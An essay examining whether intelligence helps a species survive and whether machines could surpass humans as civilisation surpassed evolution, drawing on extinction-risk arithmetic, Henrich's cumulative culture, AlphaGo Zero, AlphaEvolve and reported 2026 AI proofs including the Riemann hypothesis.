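Our survival is some evidence about the risk of extinction from natural causes. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that a species with a 1 in 87,000 risk of extinction each year would have only a 10% chance of lasting 200,000 years. Humans have lasted at least that long, so our natural risk is probably lower. Only survivors can make this calculation, which might make the past look safer than it was, but in the simplest model of this bias, correcting for it at most doubles the upper limit on the risk.

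We can learn very little from the same reasoning about dangers of our own making. Nuclear weapons have existed for 81 years. A species with a 2.8% annual risk of destroying itself would have a 10% chance of surviving that long, so we can conclude only that our annual risk is probably below 2.8%, and it could be 1% or one in a billion.

This matters because intelligence can reduce natural risks while adding new ones. If both risks are constant, a species can expect to last for

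1 / (natural risk per year + self-made risk per year)

In this invented example, intelligence removes nine-tenths of the natural risk.

| Species | Natural risk per year | Self-made risk per year | Expected lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not very intelligent | 1 in 1 million | None | 1 million years |
| Intelligent and careful | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10 million | 5 million years |
| Intelligent and careless | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1,000 | About 1,000 years |

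In this example, intelligence shortens the species' life if the self-made risk is more than about one in 1.1 million a year. This very low threshold is the best reason to take Klotz seriously. Natural extinctions are so rare that a species gains little each year by preventing them, and it could lose far more through its own carelessness. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord, who worked on the study of natural risk, put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six and attributed nearly all of it to human activity. His figure is a judgment rather than a measurement, and it includes disasters that some people would survive.

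The risks don't have to stay constant. A species might pass through a dangerous period and then learn to control its weapons. It might also get better at dealing with natural threats. Sagan put the chance of an impact large enough to destroy civilisation at about one in 2,000 per century, and argued that any long-lived civilisation would have to learn to track and stop asteroids. In 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid, Dimorphos, and shortened the time it takes to orbit a larger one by about half an hour. Dimorphos was no threat to Earth, so Klotz can still say that no species has prevented its own extinction, but deflection is no longer pure speculation. However, Sagan and Steven Ostro had warned in 1994 that anyone who can push an asteroid away from Earth might also be able to push one towards it.

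Mass extinctions are also weaker evidence against intelligence than Klotz suggests, because none of the animals in them were nearly as intelligent as people. He notes that groups living over a wide area are more likely to survive, and that a varied diet helped when the dinosaurs died out. People owe much of their range and diet to clothing, fire, boats and farming. They are large and breed slowly, which counts against them, but probably no other large mammal has a better chance of leaving survivors somewhere.

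### Success and intelligence

Persistence is not an entirely neutral measure of success. It can be defined without reference to intelligence, but somebody still has to choose it over other measures, and it favours organisms that are simple, numerous and slow to change. If success means lasting a long time, bacteria are the most successful organisms by definition. Some zircon crystals have lasted 4.4 billion years, longer than any known form of life, but nobody calls them successful. Klotz acknowledges that success could instead be measured by geographic range, total weight or number of species, and that a rich life may be worth having even if it is short.

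Most of this doesn't refute his modest conclusion. Intelligence has clearly helped humans to spread and multiply, but a few hundred thousand years is too short a time to establish that it is good for a species in the long run. The belief that intelligence always helps its owners survive is therefore a poor reason to build intelligent machines.

But none of this shows how intelligent humans are. Fast cars are still fast even though they kill more of their drivers than slow cars do. Klotz's argument even depends on humans being rather good at thinking, since a species that was bad at physics would not have built nuclear weapons.

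If a species wiped itself out, that wouldn't prove its members lacked intelligence, because a species isn't a single agent with a single goal. Under Legg and Hutter's definition, an agent that kills itself by mistake gives up all its future reward, which counts against its intelligence, but that reasoning applies to single agents. Chomsky gives the example of company directors who fully understand climate change and know that it threatens their own grandchildren. A director who put the climate before profit would lose the job to somebody who didn't. Each director may be reasoning correctly about how to keep the job, and together they can still cause a disaster. The disaster would show that people are bad at acting together, which is an important ability, but it wouldn't show how good they are at mathematics or whether a machine could be better.

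## Whether built systems could surpass humans as civilisation surpassed evolution

One reason to think that a machine could be better than us is that we have already outdone the process that made us. Evolution never produced anything as fast as Cegłowski's motorcycle, but people did. Perhaps machines will outdo people in a similar way. The analogy goes something like this:

1. Evolution produced human minds by a slow search with no foresight.
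2. Civilisation consists of those minds and what they have made, and it now solves many design problems faster and better than evolution does.
3. So a product can surpass the process that made it.
4. Built systems are products of human minds, so they might surpass humans as civilisation surpassed evolution.

Step 3 refutes the idea that nothing can make something cleverer than itself, since one counterexample is enough. Step 4 doesn't establish how likely this is. By Mayr's estimate, only one of evolution's roughly 50 billion species has founded a civilisation. People have also made countless things, such as spoons and cash registers, that had no prospect of surpassing humans.

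The analogy is also specifically about design, which civilisation does better than evolution. A cheetah can run and evolution can't, but nobody would say that cheetahs have surpassed evolution. A chess program that beats its programmers is a bit like the cheetah. The closer parallel to civilisation would be a machine that invents and discovers things better than people do.

### Civilisation against evolution

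Civilisation's largest lead over evolution is in how quickly it changes. The Wright brothers first flew in 1903, and in 1976 an American spy plane, the SR-71, reached 3,530 km/h. Birds have been flying for about 150 million years, yet the fastest bird reliably measured in level flight, a common swift, reached about 112 km/h. Falcons go faster when they dive. No organism is known to have evolved radio communication, while engineers exchange signals with the Voyager 1 probe from about 25 billion kilometres away.

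Evolution is still far ahead in other ways. The bacterium *E. coli* can build a complete copy of itself in about 20 minutes when food is plentiful, but no machine can build a copy of itself from raw materials. A broken bone heals and a salamander can regrow a leg, whereas a mechanic has to repair a cracked aeroplane wing. In 2022 a young bar-tailed godwit, a wading bird that weighs around half a kilogram, flew 13,560 kilometres from Alaska to Tasmania in 11 days without landing. A battery-powered drone of similar weight can stay in the air for about half an hour.

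Some built systems use energy more efficiently than evolved ones. An ordinary solar panel turns about 20% of the energy in sunlight into electricity, while most crops store about 1%. But crops like wheat grow from seed, without the factory needed to make a solar panel.

Chemists who want a better enzyme often still use evolution to find it. They mutate a gene at random, keep the versions that work best and repeat. Frances Arnold shared the 2018 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for developing this method. So step 2 is true of many design problems and false of others, and civilisation doesn't strictly dominate evolution. If the analogy holds, we should expect machines to be far ahead of us at some things and behind at others, perhaps for a long time.

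### Cumulative culture

People had brains of about the modern size long before anyone farmed, so better brains can't explain most of what civilisation has achieved. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich attributes these achievements to *cumulative culture*, the knowledge and techniques that people pass on and improve over generations until they exceed what any one person could invent. He thinks people are unusually good at building up culture because they copy each other so closely, even when they don't know why a step is necessary.

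Henrich draws on a 2007 study in which Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tasks to two-and-a-half-year-old children, chimpanzees and orangutans. On tasks about space, quantities and causes, the children and the chimpanzees both succeeded about 68% of the time. On social tasks, such as learning a solution by watching someone else, the children succeeded about 74% of the time and the chimpanzees about 36%. The results suggest that our advantage in learning from others appears early. They don't show that adults are no better than chimpanzees at working things out alone, because toddlers' brains are still growing.

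Henrich's best-known case is Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia around 12,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, perhaps 4,000 people lived there. They used about two dozen kinds of tool, compared with hundreds on the mainland. Older archaeological layers contain bone tools and many fish bones, but both had disappeared by about 3,500 years ago. In 2004 Henrich argued that the Tasmanians were as clever as anybody else but too few to keep complicated techniques going.

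In his model, everyone in a population of *N* people tries to copy the most skilful person. Most copies are worse than the original, but a few are better by luck, and a larger population has more lucky copies for the next generation to learn from. The result is

change in average skill per generation = *β* × (0.577 + ln *N*) − *α*

where *α* is how far a typical copy falls short of the original and *β* is how much the copies vary. With *β* set at 1, the model gives these results for an easier skill and a harder one:

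| Skill | *α* | Change per generation with 4,000 people | People needed to keep the skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | 8 | +0.87 | About 1,700 |
| Harder | 10 | −1.13 | About 12,400 |

So the same 4,000 people would get better at the easier skill and gradually lose the harder one.

Other researchers have disputed both the model and the Tasmanian case. Krist Vaesen and colleagues argued in 2016 that people don't generally learn by copying the best person in the population, and that data from hunter-gatherers don't show that larger groups have more complex tools. The Tasmanians may have had good reasons to change their habits, for instance if seals and shellfish gave them more food for less work than fishing did.

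In support of Henrich, Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd found in 2010 that Pacific islands with more people tended to have more kinds of fishing gear, from 13 on Malekula, with 1,100 people, to 71 in Hawaii, with 275,000. But they had data for only ten island groups, and there were exceptions. The Trobriand Islands, with 8,000 people, had fewer kinds than Tikopia, with 1,500.

This dispute is about how much population size matters. Neither side thinks individuals invent most of what they use, which is the point that matters for the analogy.

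### Whether culture is itself a kind of evolution

Like natural selection, Henrich's model involves copying, variation and selection. Many researchers therefore regard culture as a second kind of evolution, in which techniques compete instead of genes. If they are right, step 2 exaggerates the contrast between civilisation and evolution, because civilisation is a faster form of evolution.

The analogy still holds if it is reworded slightly. Selection among techniques has surpassed selection among genes, even though genes built the brains that use the techniques. A technique can spread within a lifetime and to people unrelated to its inventor. People can abandon a bad idea without having to die. They can also make a change because they have some notion of why it would help, whereas mutations occur regardless of what an organism needs.

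Training a machine also consists largely of trying variations and keeping what works. On this view, genes, culture and machine training are similar processes running at different speeds. A human generation takes about 25 years, an engineer can test a new design in days or months, and a computer can test a short program in less than a second. But speed helps only if the test measures the right thing and some of the variations are good, and random changes to a program nearly always break it.

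### Gilligan's Island

If civilisation's power comes from cumulative culture, no individual has surpassed evolution, and perhaps no individual machine could surpass us. Cegłowski calls this "The Argument From Gilligan's Island", after a 1960s television comedy in which a brilliant professor makes a radio out of coconuts, but he and his fellow castaways never manage to build a boat. Cegłowski says people who worry about superintelligence treat intelligence as a property of individual minds when it is spread across a civilisation. He writes on Idle Words that Intel's best chip designers, stranded on a desert island, would need centuries to start making microchips again.

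He is surely right that it would take them a very long time. They would need mines, power stations and glassworks first, and so would a machine on the same island. This is a good objection to the idea that a machine could become all-powerful just by thinking hard in isolation.

In his reply for MIRI, Graves says the argument is backwards, because computers can work in groups more easily than people can. He suggests imagining a server farm with an Einstein on every blade (a thin computer that slots into a rack), rather than one colossal Einstein. Adding another Einstein only requires copying code. When one learns something, the others can quickly learn it too, and they all start with everything humanity has written down.

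Graves also illustrates how much experience a machine could pool. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day, 250 days a year, for 20 years sees 100,000 patients. Britain's National Health Service deals with about that many people every 3.6 hours, so a system trained on a year of its data would have the equivalent of about 50,000 years of medical experience. The system would probably learn less from reading the notes of a consultation than a doctor learns from holding one, but it could lose most of the benefit and still gain more experience than any doctor.

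In Henrich's formula, copying a trained model exactly would make *α* zero, so machines wouldn't lose their skills however few of them there were. But because ln *N* grows slowly, having a thousand times as many copies adds only 6.9 × *β* to the progress made in each generation. *β* would also be small if the copies all thought alike, because they would make the same mistakes.

Anthropic has reported that in August 2026 a team of agents running on its AI model Claude wrote a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that a computer could check. The agents worked in parallel for eleven days, writing intermediate statements, checking one another's statements and proving them. Staff occasionally commented on priorities or offered encouragement, but the only mathematics they wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem. However, Andrew Wiles had already proved the theorem in the 1990s, so the agents did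 not discover a new result.

Copying might speed up discovery too. In the 1980s, Tadeusz Balaban developed techniques for showing that Yang-Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound. The work was very complicated and he didn't finish it. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* describes how, in 2026, an OpenAI model built on his techniques to produce a proof, which a committee of five physicists accepted in November. The physicist Edward Witten, who helped to write the official statement of the problem, believes that ten people like Balaban would have solved it by the 1990s. If so, the main thing missing was more researchers like him, and Graves expects computers to be good at supplying the equivalent.

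Cegłowski's argument still implies that a machine should be compared with civilisation rather than with one person. A machine better than any single person might be well behind eight billion people with laboratories, libraries and markets. It wouldn't have to rebuild all that from nothing, though, because it could use the same libraries. Relying on civilisation need not prevent a machine from surpassing it, since civilisation surpassed evolution at design while still relying on evolved brains and plants.

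### Learning from outcomes

Today's language models learn first from what people have written, so some people doubt that these models could ever exceed human knowledge. A model trained to predict human text does best by writing as people write, including their mistakes. If nobody has proved a theorem, the model has no proof to imitate.

A system that only imitates people can outperform them if they make different mistakes that largely cancel out. Edwin Zhang and colleagues reported in 2024 that a model trained only on chess games by players rated up to 1,000 could play at about 1,500 when it always chose the move it calculated to be most likely. They argue that weak players blunder in different ways, so the most common move is often a good one. But this method can't produce a move that none of the players would have considered.

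A machine can find such a move by trial and error. In 2017 DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, a successor to the program that beat Lee Sedol. It was given the rules of Go but no human games, and it started by playing at random. Its neural network estimated which moves in a position were promising and who would win. The program used these estimates to search several moves ahead, which usually produced a better move than the network's estimates alone. After each game against itself, it adjusted the network so that its estimates better matched the moves the search had chosen and the game's result. The improved network made the next search better, which gave the network better moves to learn from.

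After three days and 4.9 million games of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee. DeepMind also trained a similar network on human games. That network was better at predicting professionals' moves but worse at playing Go.

This way of learning takes a great deal of practice. Someone who played ten games a day for 30 years would play about 110,000, or roughly 2% of AlphaGo Zero's total. (The original AlphaGo had also played millions of games against itself, far more than Graves suggested when he wrote that it had probably played about as many as Lee.) Chollet's definition divides by experience, so by that measure AlphaGo Zero may not have been very intelligent, even though it found better moves than anyone had taught it.

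The method that worked for Go, which has exact rules and a clear winner, also works on some problems outside games. In May 2025, Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, in which language models suggest changes to a computer program and an automatic test scores the results. The models then suggest further changes to the best programs. This is a form of evolution in which the mutations come from models trained on a lot of code.

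AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices, which are grids of numbers, using 48 multiplications. The ordinary method takes 64, and Volker Strassen's method from 1969 takes 49. AlphaEvolve's method also works for complex numbers. The reduction compounds for larger matrices, because one can treat a large matrix as a grid of smaller ones and use the method again at each level. For matrices of 1,024 by 1,024, this takes about 10% fewer multiplications than Strassen's method. DeepMind also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known solution in about 75% of them and improved on it in about 20%.

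For proofs, the test can be Lean, a programming language in which people or machines can write proofs for a computer to check. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small piece of code called the kernel checks that every step follows from basic axioms. An AI model can therefore propose thousands of arguments, even if most are bad, and keep only the ones that pass. It doesn't need a human example of the proof, but somebody must state the theorem correctly.

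### Mathematics in 2026

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. When Epoch released it in July 2025, the best AI system scored about 5%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch had corrected errors and reduced the set from 50 problems to 43, but those changes can't account for much of the difference. But mathematicians wrote the problems and knew the answers, so even a perfect score would show only that a machine could match them.

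Open problems are a better test of whether machines can do more than people. Epoch also ran AI on 68 open problems from the mathematician Paul Erdős, with a fixed budget, and it solved two. That is only 3%, but nobody who had tried these problems had solved any of them. The result is more useful because Epoch reported the failures too. When a company announces that its model has solved a famous problem, it doesn't usually say how many others the model tried.

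Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026) says AI has helped to solve hundreds of long-standing problems since September. On 26 October alone, OpenAI announced the existence result for Yang-Mills theory, a proof of the Kakeya conjecture about rotating a needle in a small space, and a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Computer scientists had long assumed this hypothesis, which is that every method of solving certain problems takes exponentially longer as the problems grow.

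Some of these results still need work. In September, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for flowing liquids and gases, in a paper and Lean code. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Anders Hansen and his team at Cambridge showed that the code doesn't match the paper's argument. Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, and OpenAI suggests that its models may have found two different proofs. Still, mathematicians can't rely on the code to verify the paper's argument.

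### The Riemann hypothesis

The most striking result concerns the Riemann hypothesis, often considered the most important unsolved problem in mathematics. In 1859, Bernhard Riemann proposed that the zeros of a certain function, apart from some easy cases, all lie on a single line. If he was right, the number of primes up to any point stays very close to the value given by a smooth formula.

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis but had raised the proportion of the zeta function's nontrivial zeros known to lie on the critical line from 41.6% to 67.2%. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said at the time that the hypothesis was no closer to a solution than it had been a week earlier. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved it, and released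 17 million lines of Lean code and a four-page note.

The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) declared "full confidence" in the proof. (Mathlib is the main library of mathematics written in Lean.) Volunteers had confirmed that the code compiled and that it proved Mathlib's existing statement of the hypothesis, which experts had already vetted. Several independently written programs had checked the proof. Two of these programs come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof, assuming standard set theory is sound.

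Experts had badly misjudged how far off a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis was. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, a post on the blog thezvi, notes that a week earlier forecasters on Metaculus still expected one around 2035. About five weeks earlier, the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested that it would take something beyond current AI, perhaps in 2050. Like Lee Sedol before his match against AlphaGo, they had probably judged mostly by what machines had managed so far.

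In this case, the machine was competing with something close to civilisation, because mathematicians had worked on the problem for 167 years, each generation learning from the last. The result also refutes the claim that a system trained on human work can't go beyond that work, since no human had a proof for the system to copy.

Alpöge helped Claude, though, by choosing the approach and guiding the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. He wrote that Claude then "far outpaced" him and supplied key steps in areas where he was not an expert. In a news report reposted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, Steven Strogatz of Cornell University compares them to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse". Together they may outperform any person working alone, but the result doesn't show how well Claude would do without Alpöge.

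This makes it a poor example of a machine surpassing humans by itself, but quite a good parallel to civilisation. Civilisation contained evolved minds when it surpassed evolution, so a system can surpass people and still contain people. So far, we can say that people with these machines have surpassed people without them.

It is also unclear whether Claude had new ideas or combined existing ones. Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, told Hindustan Times that OpenAI's October proof of a weaker version of the hypothesis used many things that people had "toyed with". Perhaps they had lacked the courage, foresight or mental capacity to put them together. He thinks the full proof has "completely different ingredients", but his colleague James Maynard thinks it is too early to say whether it contains deep new theory. Even if Claude only combined known ideas, that would be a weak criticism,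 because people make most of their inventions that way too. A mind that could reliably find combinations we miss would be better than us at something we value.

Mathematicians also want to know why the hypothesis is true, and so far nobody can tell them. Alpöge first said that Claude's explanation in ordinary language ran to more than 250,000 pages, but later admitted he was joking. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) puts the real length at 60,000. Reading it at ten pages a day would take about 16 years. By contrast, one of the independent programs in Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) accepted the whole formal proof in under half an hour.

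An explanation too deep for humans would count against Deutsch, but this proof isn't yet an example of one. Alpöge thinks most of the proof is unnecessary and expects others to simplify it enormously. For now, though, people have to trust a result they can't follow. Brian Conrad of Stanford called it "completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author didn't fully understand.

### Research without a clear test

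Eliezer Yudkowsky reacted to the proof by predicting that the same methods would make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", which he thinks includes making better AI. If AI could do that, it would be the closest parallel to civilisation, because machines would take over the design work that produced them. Some AI research has clear tests, such as whether a program runs faster. But researchers also have to choose worthwhile questions and decide what their results mean, and no program can check those judgements as Lean checks a proof.

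In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues published *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave AI agents the research questions from two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents, which used Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ended much the same way.

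Two papers are a very small sample, and people may judge someone else's work on their own question harshly. The models were also older than those behind the autumn's results in mathematics, so newer ones might do better. But the study suggests that doing the engineering is not enough, and the rest is harder to learn from outcomes because an expert has to judge each one. AlphaGo Zero learned from 4.9 million game results in three days, and an expert giving one opinion a day would take more than 13,000 years to give that many. People learn to judge research from far fewer examples, and a machine would probably have to do the same.
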